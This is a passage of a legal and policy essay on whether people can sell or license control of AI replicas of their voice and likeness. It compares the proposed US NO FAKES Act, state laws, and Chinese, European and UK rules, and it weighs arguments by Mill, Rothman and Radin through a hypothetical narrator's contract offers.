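The ten-year cap is harder to apply when the first contract takes the decision to renew away from Ruth. If the contract lets the company extend the licence for a second decade without her consent, a court could reasonably treat the two terms as one twenty-year licence and end it after ten, because the cap applies to the licence's duration. But Ruth could instead sign two licences on the same afternoon, with the second starting on the day the first ends. Each would last exactly ten years, and the bill has no rule on how far ahead a licence may begin.

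Courts have rejected similar workarounds before. California law limits the enforcement of personal-service contracts to seven years, and in 1944 an appeals court there refused to let Warner Bros. extend Olivia de Havilland's contract by adding the time she had been suspended. The bill could prevent such workarounds more dependably than the courts by requiring the person to sign any renewal during the last year of the existing licence.

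Waivers present a similar problem. The bill regulates assignments and licences, but a company could instead ask Ruth for a permanent promise not to sue over her replica. That promise would let the company use her clone for the rest of her life, though it would not exclude competitors. The bill does not say whether such a promise counts as a licence. The best answer is that it is a non-exclusive licence, so the ten-year cap applies.

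### Ruth's four offers under the bill

The permanent assignment in offer (a) would fail. The company might ask a court to treat it as a ten-year exclusive licence, but a transfer of everything for every purpose probably wouldn't include the reasonably specific description of uses that a licence needs. In that case, the company would hold no federal right. The bill doesn't cover whether Ruth would have to return the lump sum, so that would depend on state contract law.

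Offer (b), the ten-year exclusive licence, is lawful, and ten years is the longest term the bill allows. Ruth would have to sign it herself, and the contract would have to describe the planned audiobooks and advertisements. The company could keep the embedding after the licence ends, since storage alone is not a violation, but it would need a new licence to make another audiobook with it.

The single-game licence in offer (c) easily satisfies the bill. The description would not cover a clone in the sequel, so Ruth could object to one, but the studio could keep selling the original game indefinitely.

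The bill would apply to half of the agent service in offer (d). It would cover the telephone voice, which is a replica of Ruth's, but not the emails, fee negotiations and bookings. The service would need a signed licence describing how it uses the voice, and general terms accepted with a click might not describe that use well enough. If the service replaced the clone with a stock voice but kept Ruth's phrasing, her rates and its record of her habits, the bill would not apply. The bill also gives her no claim to the agent's memory.

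Ruth would also be subject to a rule that none of the offers mentions. The bill lets a company sue over unauthorised replicas of a "sound recording artist" if it has an exclusive contract for the artist's recording services or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recorded performances. The definition of the artist is wide enough to include a professional audiobook narrator. A publisher with either agreement could therefore sue someone Ruth would rather leave alone, even if she had never licensed her replica right to the publisher. It could not sue over a replica that she had validly authorised while she held the right.

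### Rothman's objection

Rothman has opposed successive versions of the bill. In February 2024 she told a House subcommittee that the two drafts then under discussion would let a company own or control a person's voice and likeness forever. By 2025 the sponsors had added a ten-year cap. That November she told Popp, in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, that the revised bill was "much better than prior versions" but still failed on the two points she cares about most.

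One question is whether the person agreed to the particular replica that the public sees. Rothman argued that a ten-year licence lets a company make someone's replica say things for a decade without showing that person the script. She calls this "deceptive authorization" because the person has consented on paper but may know nothing about the performance. She also objected that representatives could sign without supervision and that use might continue after a licence expired. Earlier in 2025 she had warned that people could unknowingly authorise pornography featuring their replicas.

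Her other point is that a replica can deceive the public. Even if Ruth approves every word, listeners may believe that she recorded them herself, and a licence protects only Ruth.

The substitute resolves her complaint about representatives, at least for adults who license outside a collective agreement. It also addresses her concern about seizure by creditors. But the bill now plainly permits use after expiry, despite her objection. It does not require labels on authorised replicas, so her point about the public still stands.

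The arguments over particular uses are more evenly balanced. A company that licensed Ruth's voice for audiobooks could not put the clone in a pornographic film, because the licence's description of permitted uses would not cover it. But C-IP2 noted that the version Rothman criticised already required a reasonably specific description, and she evidently thought that was not enough. She is right that describing a category of uses is very different from approving a particular performance. A description such as "dramatic roles in feature films" could cover a part that the actor would have refused at any price.

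Requiring approval of every use would not work for some products. The agent in offer (d) composes its sentences during a telephone call, and a game character may do the same while someone plays, so nobody can approve those lines in advance. For such products, a list of forbidden subjects would protect Ruth better than a right of approval she could never exercise. A film studio or an advertiser has a finished script and plenty of time to ask, and in those cases Rothman's demand is practical as well as fair.

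Supporters of the bill put more weight on the ban on assignment. ITIF, a technology policy institute, argued in *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026) that the ban keeps performers in control of their likenesses and protects them from coercion. This is true over a career but less so within any one contract. A studio that can tell a young actor to sign or lose the part can no longer demand her right permanently, but it can still demand it for ten years. If she signs at twenty-two, she gets control back at thirty-two, perhaps with a lawyer and a reputation that she lacked the first time. That is worth having, but she has less control in the meantime than ITIF's argument suggests.

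Rothman (2025), in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, also complained that the bill had grown to 39 pages in an effort to satisfy Google and other large technology companies. A federal replica right would be valuable property, and she expects it to enlarge the market in replicas. The bill's sponsors can fairly answer that this market already exists, with weaker rules.

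### What the states restrict

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, the best known of the state laws, gives people a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, and it covers simulated voices. Musicians campaigned for it as protection against AI. But the act makes the right "freely assignable and licensable", sets no limit on how long an assignment or license can last, and has no special rule for replica contracts. A record company with an exclusive contract can also sue to enforce the artist's right. Offer (a) would be lawful in Tennessee. Although the act protects Ruth from strangers who clone her voice, it does little to protect her from a contract she signs herself.

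California, New York and Illinois took another approach in 2024. California's AB 2602 makes a replica term in a contract for personal or professional services unenforceable if three conditions are all met:

- The term allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose agreement covers replicas.

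The New York and Illinois rules follow the same pattern. A term fails only if all three conditions hold, so a vague term can survive if a lawyer negotiated it, and a precise term can survive with no lawyer at all. For example, "The company may use a replica of Ruth's voice in all its advertisements for the rest of her life" is specific despite its alarming breadth. The federal bill is stricter, since a lawyer's involvement would not make a vague licence valid and a clear description would not extend a licence beyond ten years.

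These contract rules also apply only to agreements for services. Ruth can invoke them if a company hires her to narrate a book and adds a sweeping replica clause. But if a company pays her a lump sum for the right to her voice and asks for no work, as in offer (a), it can argue that there is no services contract to regulate, so the laws may not cover the sale that takes the most from her.

| Law | Outright sale by a living adult | Cap on licence length | When a replica term fails |
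|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act, substitute (not in force) | Barred, along with seizure | Ten years, except under collective agreements | No personal signature, or no reasonably specific description |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Allowed | None | Ordinary contract law only |
| California, AB 2602 | Not addressed | None | Vague term, no lawyer or union, services contract |
| New York, contract rule | Not addressed | None | Much the same test as California |
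| Illinois, contract and publicity statutes | Allowed, though creditors cannot take the right | None | Much the same test as California |

New York has gone a little further for fashion models. Its Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, requires a model's clear written consent to a replica, covering the scope, purpose, pay and duration of its use. That makes it harder for an agency to bury the permission in a general management contract. But a model can still agree to a very long term.

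### Two rights in one voice

The federal bill would not replace these laws. It would pre-empt (displace) state claims over replicas in expressive works, but keep claims that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's act would therefore survive, as would the Californian and New York contract rules, which took effect one day before the cut-off. States that created new replica claims in 2026 would lose them for expressive works, unless the claims concern sexually explicit or election-related replicas. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* describes this effect more broadly than the clause does, as "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas".

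Rothman told Popp that this would add "a new layer of conflicting rights" to the existing ones. For example, suppose Ruth lives in Tennessee and, after the bill becomes law, permanently sells her state right to the audio company. The federal ban covers only the new federal right, so it would not cancel the Tennessee sale. Ruth would still hold the federal right, and the company could not publish a clone without a licence from her. But the company would hold the state right, and could sue in Tennessee if she published one without its permission.

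Ruth and the company could then block each other. The company can wait, but Ruth may have to buy back the state right in her own voice or grant the company the federal licence to get any use out of it. This could happen because the bill would make the federal right inalienable but still let people sell the older state right. Congress could prevent it by also voiding any assignment of a living person's state right where replicas are concerned.

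## How do other countries treat the right to one's face and voice?

China and much of continental Europe treat control of a person's face and voice as part of the person, so in principle nobody can buy it outright. People there still license their likenesses, and companies pay well to use them. These countries differ mainly in how easily a person can end a licence early, which the American laws barely address. Denmark's government wants a right modelled on copyright instead, and the United Kingdom has no general right of this kind.

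### Permission without sale

Civil-law countries group the right to one's image with the rights to life, bodily integrity and reputation. A person can sell her car because it is separate from her, but on this view her voice is not, so no contract can transfer her right to it. She can still license uses that would otherwise be unlawful. A company that pays for a licence gains a defence if she sues and a contract claim if she breaks her promise. Its rights against her come only from the contract and end with it.

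European countries apply the model unevenly. Valérie-Laure Benabou, a French law professor and contributor to *Deepfakes* (Binker Cosen, Rothman and colleagues, 2026), notes that Spain's constitution protects a person's image as a separate right, while French judges derived theirs from a privacy article in the Civil Code. She finds no consensus among EU members even on whether people can license or assign such rights.

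### China's Civil Code

China has the clearest rule against giving up these rights. Its Civil Code, in force since January 2021, has a whole book on personality rights, and Article 992 provides that nobody may waive, transfer or inherit them. This bars both assignments and blanket waivers, the two ways American companies obtain permanent control. Article 993 still allows people to license their names, portraits and similar attributes, unless a law or the nature of the right forbids it.

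The Code also regulates the licence itself:

- If the parties disagree about what a portrait licence permits, Article 1021 tells the court to read the disputed term in favour of the person portrayed.
- If the contract has no clear end date, Article 1022 lets either side end it at any time with reasonable notice.
- If the contract has a fixed term, the same article lets the person portrayed, but not the company, end it early for a "proper reason", again with notice. She must compensate the company for its loss unless the reason was outside her responsibility.

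The Code does not define a proper reason. Ruth would presumably have one if a company used her voice to sell a medicine that turned out to be dangerous, but not if a competitor made her a better offer.

Under these rules offer (a), the permanent assignment, would fail. Offer (b) would be valid, and so would a licence three times as long, because the Code sets no maximum term. The federal bill in the United States instead sets a ten-year limit and allows no early exit. The Chinese rule would help Ruth more if something went badly wrong in the second year. But if she might owe the company its lost profits, she may never dare to end the licence early, and then she would be better off with a fixed end date.

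Article 1023 extends the rules on licensing portraits to the licensing of "names and the like", and the rules on protecting portraits to the voice. Because of this difference in wording, a company could argue that a voice actor is protected against unauthorised use but has no right to leave a licence early. The argument is weak, since "and the like" easily covers a voice, but a careful voice actor would still write a right to leave early into her contract.

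### The Beijing voice case

The Beijing Internet Court applied the voice provision to synthetic speech in April 2024, in what Chinese media described as the country's first case of its kind. The plaintiff, a voice actor surnamed Yin, had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. The media company gave the recordings to a software company and allowed it to use, copy and modify them for its products. The software company built a text-to-speech voice from them and sold it through a cloud platform. A reseller supplied the voice to the operator of a dubbing app, and Yin came across her own voice in videos she had never worked on.

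The court held that a synthetic voice falls within a person's rights if listeners can connect it to that person by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. Those listeners may be the general public or people in the relevant field, so Yin did not have to be famous. The court also held that the media company's copyright did not entitle it to authorise an AI version of her voice. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), and the software company and the app operator to apologise. The app operator, the cloud platform and the reseller owed no damages because they had not been at fault.

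In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, copyright did not let the actors object to new speech by their voice clones. In the Beijing case, the other side owned the copyright in the recordings, but this did not change the outcome. Selling recordings of one's voice in China does not transfer the rights to the voice itself.

However, the ruling did not test Article 992, because Yin won on the ground that she had never agreed to an AI version. If her recording contract had allowed one, the court would have had to decide the harder questions for anyone who signs a standard form today, which are how much such a clause covers and whether the signer can end it.

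### Germany and Spain

Germany's highest civil court developed a general right of personality from the constitution's guarantees of dignity and free development and from a tort provision in the Civil Code. Benabou describes this right as non-transferable. German judges recognise that it covers both personal interests, such as not appearing in a false or degrading light, and a commercial interest in the money that a name or face can earn.

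German courts recognize the commercial interest mostly through the money they award. A motor scooter manufacturer used a photograph of the actor Paul Dahlke on a scooter in an advertisement without his permission, and in 1956 the Federal Court of Justice awarded him the fee he could have charged. In August 2025 a Berlin court used the same measure against a YouTuber who had used an AI voice resembling that of Bruce Willis's German dubbing actor in two videos. It awarded the actor €4,000.

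Whether a living person can sell the commercial part by itself remains unsettled. In 1986, a company that had acquired the merchandising rights to the pop singer Nena's image sued a trader who sold unlicensed pictures of her. The Federal Court of Justice declined to say whether she could transfer such a right, but it let the company collect a licence fee from the trader. The company thus got roughly what Haelan wanted in the baseball-card case, without the court recognising it as the owner of Nena's image. In 1999, in a case about Marlene Dietrich, the court let the commercial part pass to an heir.

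Some lawyers would go further and let people sell the commercial part of the right while keeping the personal part as a safeguard. But most uses of a replica involve both interests. If Ruth sold the commercial part permanently, she could still object to a pornographic film or a fake confession, but probably not to hundreds of furniture advertisements, which could ruin her career as a narrator of serious fiction without harming anyone's dignity.

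Spain gives more weight to the right to withdraw consent. Its 1982 law on honour, privacy and image makes the image right inalienable and declares any waiver of its protection void. A person may consent to particular uses and revoke that consent at any time, without the proper reason that the Chinese rule requires for fixed terms. She must then compensate the other side, including for its "justified expectations". In both countries the company gets money but cannot insist on keeping the likeness. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a liability rule protects the licensee while an inalienability rule protects the person.

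### What French authors cannot sell

French copyright law has the best-known inalienable rights in the creative industries. An author can sell the economic rights in a book or song, which are the rights to copy it and earn money from it. But she keeps her moral rights, including the rights to be named and to object to distortion, even if a contract says otherwise. Performers have similar moral rights.

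The singer Jean Ferrat used his moral right against a compilation album that, in Benabou's account, combined one of his songs with pro-Nazi ones. In 2006 France's highest court ruled that the owner of the economic rights could not decide on such a compilation alone. The producer needed Ferrat's specific permission because the other songs might alter the meaning of his. Rothman wants a similar rule for replicas, under which a general licence would not cover a use that changes what the person appears to be saying.

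French authors can even withdraw a published work after selling the rights, provided they compensate the buyer in advance. Withdrawals are rare because few authors can afford the compensation. The French recording, publishing and film industries have operated under these rules for generations, which is decent evidence that buyers can tolerate a permanent veto over a narrow set of uses.

Moral rights are only a partial model for replicas because they protect a work or a performance, and a clone of Ruth reading a new text may contain neither. Benabou would solve this by reading "performance" broadly. She argues that nobody would build a fake Janis Joplin song from interviews, so the value of such a replica comes from performances the singer gave. That argument covers singers and perhaps narrators, but not a schoolteacher whose voice somebody copied from a voicemail. Ferrat's objection also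 depended on a change of meaning, which a dull advertisement in Ruth's cloned voice doesn't involve.

Outside copyright, French law is much less strict about which rights people can sign away. In 2008 the same court treated the sale of image rights as a matter of freedom of contract, and it upheld a model's agreement because the contract set clear enough limits on duration, territory, media and context.

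### Withdrawing consent under EU data law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems to let people end any licence of their face or voice. Under Article 7, anyone who has consented to the use of her personal data, which includes a voice or image that identifies her, may withdraw that consent at any time, as easily as she gave it. Benabou considers this protection substantial, but overstates it by writing that whoever controls the data must delete it on request. The duty to delete has conditions and exceptions.

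Suppose Ruth licenses her voice to a publisher in Berlin, which makes forty audiobooks with a clone of it, and then she withdraws her consent. Under the GDPR, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the publisher did nothing wrong in producing the books. But selling them still involves processing her voice, and the publisher now needs a legal basis other than consent for that. It would probably argue that it had always relied on its contract with Ruth, not on her consent. The GDPR permits processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned, and the right to withdraw consent does not apply to that basis.

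Even if this argument fails, the duty to erase gives way where freedom of expression requires it, and EU countries must make exemptions for journalism and artistic work. An audiobook of a novel has a strong claim to such an exemption, unlike a soap advertisement. The publisher also cannot recall copies that customers have already downloaded. The law firm Macfarlanes similarly concludes in *Protect yourself at all times* that the rights to erasure and objection give no clear-cut basis for preventing the commercial use of a replica.

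Withdrawal is more useful against the likeness model than against the finished books. The publisher's model is a file of numbers that has Ruth's name on it and exists to reproduce her voice, so it is very likely personal data. Once the contract has ended, the publisher would struggle to justify keeping the file for future projects. The American federal bill has no equivalent, since it does not forbid merely storing such a file. Removing a voice from a large shared model trained on it is a separate technical problem.

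### Denmark's copyright model

Denmark would be the first EU country to protect everyone's face and voice with a right modelled on copyright. According to Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026), European rights over face and voice have traditionally been defensive and non-transferable, while the Danish right would be potentially transferable.

Danish parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, but the planned start dates of 31 March and 1 July 2026 both passed without a law in force. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). She hopes it will take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Parliament still had to approve it, The News International's *Denmark moves to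 ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted.

*Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, describes two protections in the draft that Denmark submitted to the Commission. Anyone could object to the publication of a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice, and performers could object to imitations of their performances. Satire, parody and social criticism were exempt, unless the imitation was misinformation that seriously endangered other people. The October bill keeps a similar exception.

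The Danish government chose copyright mainly to get imitations removed faster. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the draft would give people a legal basis for reporting imitations to online platforms as illegal content. Benabou doubts that this will work, because copyright owners already have great difficulty getting platforms to act. The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz makes the more basic objection that copyright exists to get works shared and paid for, so it is an odd tool for stopping people from sharing something. The Danish parliament's culture committee (Kulturudvalget) put his objection to the minister in *Spørgsmål 26*.

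Benabou also fears what people will do with a right they can trade. She imagines a father selling his children's likenesses, and she notes that the terms of many social networks already grant the company an unlimited licence over whatever users post. A network could claim that this licence covers avatars of its members.

Most of these fears are about transfer, but the government wants to get replicas removed, and a law can allow removal without allowing transfer. One sentence making the right unassignable would prevent the father's sale without affecting any takedown request. A ban on assignment would not cover the social network's licence, so Denmark would also need something like the American bill's requirement of a signed and reasonably specific description of each use.

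### The United Kingdom and the proposal for an unwaivable right

English law gives nobody a general right to their own image. Rihanna stopped the retailer Topshop from selling a T-shirt with her face on it, but only by proving that shoppers would think she had approved it. Her claim, called passing off, protects commercial goodwill. *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?* (Bosher, 2026) explains that this claim fails for most victims of deepfakes, because they have no such goodwill, and for clones that the audience knows to be fake. Performers' rights may not help either, because they cover recordings of a performance, and a cloned voice speaking new lines may not copy one.

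In a report of 18 March 2026, the government accepted that the current law may be inadequate. It promised to explore options, including a new personality or replica right, according to the law firm CMS in *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026). It also plans a consultation, but according to Macfarlanes, little is known about what the new right would contain.

Bosher proposes an automatic right in a person's voice, image, name and likeness, whether or not the use is commercial. It would last until 70 years after death, with exceptions for criticism, review, quotation and news reporting. It would always belong to the person and never to an employer, partly because of software that builds a "digital twin" of an employee from emails, messages and project records, although a right in voice and likeness might not cover a model of how someone works. Above all, nobody could waive the right, and anyone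 who transferred it would be entitled to a payment fixed by statute.

Authors in the UK, much as in France, have moral rights that they cannot assign. But British law lets them waive those rights in writing, and publishers and broadcasters routinely ask them to. A ban on assignment that still allows waivers therefore protects only people with enough bargaining power to refuse.

"Unwaivable" could mean two things here, though, and Bosher does not clearly choose between them. She provides for a payment on transfer, which suggests that transfers would still be lawful. In that case offer (a) might still be allowed as long as the audio company paid Ruth the statutory amount, and the rule would protect her income but not her control. Under British law, authors and performers who transfer certain rental rights already keep a claim to fair payment that they cannot sign away. On the stricter reading,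 Ruth could never bind herself not to object, and no studio could safely rely on her licence. The Chinese Code avoids this problem by forbidding people to give up the right while expressly allowing them to license it, and a British statute would need to do the same.

The technology companies object to the right itself. Google told the government that a personality right would threaten creative and free expression. OpenAI argued that existing law can already deal with unauthorised replicas, and that targeted legislation could fill any gaps. OpenAI's argument is weak for someone like Ruth, who would fall into the gaps that Bosher identifies. Google's is stronger, because the right Bosher proposes would cover names and non-commercial uses, and so would affect biographies, documentaries and much ordinary conversation online. The Danish bill poses less of a threat to expression because it covers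 only realistic imitations. But neither company's argument is relevant to whether people should be able to waive the right, and Parliament could pass a narrow right that nobody can sign away.

The actors' union Equity reports that 93% of its members want new legal protection against AI reproductions of their performances. This is strong support for a right to stop others from making such reproductions, but the figure doesn't show how many members would accept a limit on their own freedom to sell that right.

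### Does a licensing market survive a ban on assignment?

People can earn money from their likeness even where the law bars them from selling the right to it. Footballers in Spain cannot sell their image right itself, but they commonly place its commercial use in companies that license it to clubs and sponsors. The practice is so established that Spanish tax law has special rules for the income. China's civil code also prevents anyone from buying a person's likeness outright. In June 2025, AI avatars of the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao and a co-host sold about 55 million yuan of goods (roughly $7.7 million) there in a shopping broadcast of about six hours.

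Some buyers also accept time limits that no law requires. Khaby Lame, who has more followers than anyone else on TikTok, announced the sale of his company to Rich Sparkle Holdings of Hong Kong in a deal reportedly worth $975 million. According to Macfarlanes, the buyer would get exclusive worldwide rights to an AI twin of him for 36 months, less than a third of the period that the American bill would allow. The buyer accepted this limit even in a deal of that size, though the price is weak evidence of what the twin is worth, because it covers the whole company and comes from an announcement.

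None of these deals shows how much more the buyers would have paid for permanent ownership. They also involve famous people whose lawyers can get them good terms under almost any rule. There is less evidence about people in Yin's position, who sign whatever a media company sends them.

A ban on assigning personality rights can also fail to cover the transaction that causes the harm. The perfumer Jo Malone sold her business and the brand bearing her name to Estée Lauder, and she and the company are again in dispute after the fashion chain Zara printed her name on packaging for a joint product. She had sold a trade mark and agreed to restrictions on using her own name in the beauty trade. A ban on selling her personality rights would have prevented neither the sale nor the restrictions, unless the statute also limited what a buyer can do with a living person's name.

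## Does selling control of a replica amount to selling part of one's freedom?

Permanently selling control of a replica for all purposes takes away some of the seller's freedom, because the buyer can decide what she appears to say and can stop her from earning money with her own voice. The loss is much smaller than the usual comparison with slavery suggests. The arguments from freedom are strong against open-ended control over a living person but weak against narrow permissions, even permanent ones.

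### Mill on selling oneself

The usual starting point is a passage in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought the state should leave adults alone unless they harm others, yet he would not let a person sell himself into slavery. Rothman relies on his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The law enforces people's bargains about their own lives out of respect for their freedom.
2. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of that freedom in a single act.
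3. Respect for freedom is therefore no reason to enforce that bargain.

This argument applies even to a seller who had good advice and a fair price, but only if he gives up everything at once. Ruth Calder would not do that by accepting offer (a), the permanent assignment. She could still move house, change profession, vote, or criticize the audio company in a newspaper. Mill himself distinguished resigning one's freedom from accepting particular limits on it, which he said ordinary life constantly requires.

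Another of Mill's arguments fits Ruth's case better. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he wrote that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, except when they try to decide irrevocably what will be good for them in the distant future. He thought the law should therefore be wary of perpetual contracts. Ruth may know what her voice is worth this year, but she can't know what a clone of it will be able to do in 2050, or what she will hate to hear it say by then.

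That argument is paternalist, and it could rest on either of two reasons Calabresi and Melamed list, self-binding or what they call true paternalism, in which lawmakers overrule the seller. If self-binding were the only reason for a ban, the state could offer a voluntary register instead, like the lists gamblers join so that casinos will turn them away. A young actor who feared she would sign anything for a first role could add her name and become unable to sell. But a studio could check the register and hire somebody else. A ban that covers everyone removes that disadvantage, though it also binds a sixty-year-old narrator who wants to sell her voice and retire. For her the ban is true paternalism, and its defenders need a reason other than self-binding to justify overruling her.

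### Speaking for someone, and silencing her

Rothman's main argument appeals to freedoms that nobody can sell in any case:

- No one can transfer her liberty, her freedom of speech or her freedom of association to another person.
- Whoever owns her right of publicity can make her appear to speak, endorse products and support causes, and can stop her from doing so herself.
- The owner therefore holds part of those freedoms, so the right should stay with her.

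Her example is the actor James Franco. Suppose he believes in natural food and wants to tell people that he loves Greek yogurt. A company that owned his right of publicity could block the endorsement even if he was unpaid, perhaps because it wanted to negotiate its own deal with Chobani. It could use his face to promote Yoplait, which in the example contains a corn syrup he opposes. It could also put him in an advertisement for ExxonMobil, whatever he thought of that company's record on the environment or gay rights.

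Other laws would give Franco only limited help. Defamation law covers only false statements. False endorsement is hard to prove against a company that owns the right to endorse products in his name. However, Rothman notes that federal advertising rules, which require a celebrity's continuing approval, might stop some of these advertisements.

The premise about the owner's power is sound, but the extent of that power is uncertain. An owner generally can't use the right to suppress news or commentary, so Franco could probably still praise Greek yogurt in an interview. Rothman asks whether someone who had sold her right could pose for a magazine's fashion pages, or even give away an autograph, without permission. If she has to consult a lawyer before signing an autograph, she has lost some freedom even if the lawyer says yes.

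The premise that nobody can sell these freedoms needs more qualification, because people often sell small parts of them. For example, an employee settles a dispute and promises never to discuss it. A government worker accepts limits on what she can say while she holds the job, an example that Rothman herself gives. The American constitution also mainly restrains governments, so a private company that pays for someone's silence ordinarily does not violate it. But nobody can hand over the whole freedom. The argument therefore counts against a wholesale transfer of someone's identity, but not against a promise to endorse only one brand of yogurt.

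In *Foreclosing on Fame*, Jacoby and Zimmerman (2002) doubt that commercial associations deserve this kind of protection. They argue that celebrities who object to an advertisement are mostly expressing personal taste, while the constitutional freedom of association is clearest for political groups. Their own article contains a good counterexample. Don Newcombe, a former baseball pitcher and recovering alcoholic, sued over a beer advertisement with a drawing that strongly resembled him.

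The law professor Mark McKenna argues that such cases matter because the products and companies people associate with express their values. A stranger who controls those associations can write part of the "text" of their identity, in the phrase Rothman takes from him. McKenna's argument can't require complete control over one's identity, since journalists, critics and fans also shape how a public figure is seen. Rothman answers that Madonna's public helped to create her image, but she could always respond and change it. On this view, the law should protect a person's ability to take part in defining herself. A replica threatens that ability more directly than criticism does, because its owner can speak as Madonna rather than just about her.

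### The comparison with slavery

In 1905, in the *Pavesich* case over the insurance advertisement, Georgia's Supreme Court compared a man whose picture an advertiser uses without permission to a slave "held to service by a merciless master". Many Georgians born into slavery were still alive at the time, and the artist in the case had lost control of one photograph. Rothman concedes that actual enslavement is a much greater harm, but she thinks the comparison conveys how serious it is to give someone else control of one's public self.

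She used it again in her interview with Popp, where she also pointed out that people may not sell their votes. But that ban has a different basis. It exists mainly to protect everyone else from a corrupt election, and a person who sells his vote may lose very little. Replicas can also harm other people by deceiving listeners, but that is a reason to regulate all replicas, including authorised ones.

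Non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to work in their trade after leaving a job, are a closer comparison. Courts often refuse to enforce these clauses when they last too long or cover too much, and can do so without finding that the employee has been enslaved. Offer (a) is bad enough to justify limits because it is like a non-compete clause that lasts for life and also lets the former employer send out a double under the employee's name.

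### Can anyone separate an identity from a living person?

Rothman also argues that a true sale is impossible, whatever its merits, because people can transfer only what they can separate from themselves. No one can separate a living person from her identity, and the right of publicity has no content without that person, so she can't transfer that right. A federal appeals court took a similar view in 1935, writing that "fame is not merchandise" in *Hanna Manufacturing v. Hillerich & Bradsby*, a dispute between baseball bat makers over the use of players' names.

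Her evidence is that buyer and seller can still harm each other after the sale. If an outside company had owned Tiger Woods's right of publicity, his scandals would still have destroyed much of the right's value, and the company's advertisements could have damaged his career. Someone who sells a car has no such connection to it afterward.

This shows that the buyer and seller remain connected, but not that the sale failed. An investor can buy a stranger's life insurance policy. That policy also has no content apart from one living person, and its value depends on how long he lives. Under offer (a), Ruth keeps her identity but transfers to the company the legal power to stop others from using it, which fits Rothman's own distinction between the identity-holder and the publicity-holder.

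Some defenders of sale make the opposite mistake and treat the commercial persona as something a person can take off. In *Unmasking the Right of Publicity*, Marlan (2020) notes that "persona" originally meant a mask, and criticises the law's division between a public mask and a true self. Rothman rightly replies that public and private identities overlap. If Ruth's clone advertises a payday lender, for example, her neighbours will ask her about it.

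Replicas make the separability argument harder to state. A company can copy Ruth's voice embedding to another computer and generate speech while she sleeps, so in a technical sense her voice is now easy to separate from her. But listeners will still attribute the speech to her. Part of Rothman's argument survives, because the buyer gains power over someone who has to live with the results. That is a good reason to restrict the sale, but it does not make the sale impossible.

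### Does a sale defeat the purpose of the right?

Rothman then asks whether letting people transfer a right serves the reasons for having it. She reviews the usual justifications for the right of publicity and finds that none requires outright sale. Defenders of sale have an answer in each case, some better than others.

| Reason for the right | Rothman's objection to outright sale | Possible reply |
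|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and dignity | Someone else now makes the choices | Deciding to sell is a choice too |
| Reward for building a reputation | Fees and licences already provide it | Some people prefer a lump sum |
| Preventing unjust enrichment | A buyer may get a young athlete's right for almost nothing and keep the later gains | A share of later profits would fix that without a ban |
| Telling the public what people really endorse | The person shown no longer chooses the product | A label could disclose who approved the advertisement |

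The outcome depends mostly on the autonomy row. The buyer of Ruth's identity right gets a continuing say in her work and reputation, so her one decision to sell displaces many later decisions of the kind the right exists to protect. A home also protects its owner's privacy and independence, and the law lets her sell it because control over a home includes the power to give it up. But the buyer of a home gets no say in where the seller lives next. Rothman's test therefore works well against a permanent sale of everything, but much less well against the sale of one use, such as the permanent right to use Ruth's voice for a single cartoon character, because she would still make nearly all of her later decisions herself.

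Rothman's later work also makes a single answer harder to defend. Post and Rothman's *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* identifies four interests behind the right: performance, commercial value, control over one's identity, and dignity. Lawmakers could let people sell the commercial interest while keeping the other three with the person. Rothman had rejected such a division in 2012 because even a purely commercial use can injure someone's dignity. Some uses do, but the law could let Ruth veto those and still sell the rest.

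### Does a price degrade the person?

Radin's objection is to the market itself. In *Market-Inalienability* (Radin, 1987), she distinguishes property that money can replace from property that has become part of its owner's life, as a wedding ring might. Other things, such as bodily integrity, are in her view too personal to be property at all. She argues as follows:

- People's attributes, including their work, character and commitments, make them the particular individuals they are.
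- Those who think of such attributes as replaceable goods with a price will come to think of people in the same way.
- That leads to a worse kind of human life, so some attributes should stay out of the market.

Radin thinks freedom requires conditions in which people can develop properly, as well as the ability to trade what they like. Every ban on sales limits that ability, but a ban that protects those conditions can still make people freer, so she does not regard it as paternalism.

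In *Invaluable Goods*, a review of her later book on the subject, the economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that the state is any better than individuals at judging which goods are too personal to sell. He also found no clear evidence of how market language affects behaviour. Both objections apply to voices. Ruth has charged for hers by the hour for years, and her friends show no sign of regarding her as interchangeable with other narrators.

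Radin's argument also gives no more reason to forbid the permanent sale of a voice than a one-day licence, since both put a price on it. And market-inalienability forbids only selling, so Ruth could still give her right away permanently. A company that paid her nothing, as the college athletes said happened to them, would have the same control over her as one that paid a million dollars.

Rothman accepts only part of Radin's case. She points out that people in a capitalist society earn money from aspects of themselves without becoming mere commodities, and that most people in publicity disputes wanted to earn money from their fame. But she accepts that talk of money has led courts and lawyers to overlook injuries to dignity. She also objects to forced commercialisation, as when a creditor takes over the image of someone who has always refused to advertise. On both points she is concerned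 with who decides, whereas Radin questions whether aspects of a person should have a price at all.

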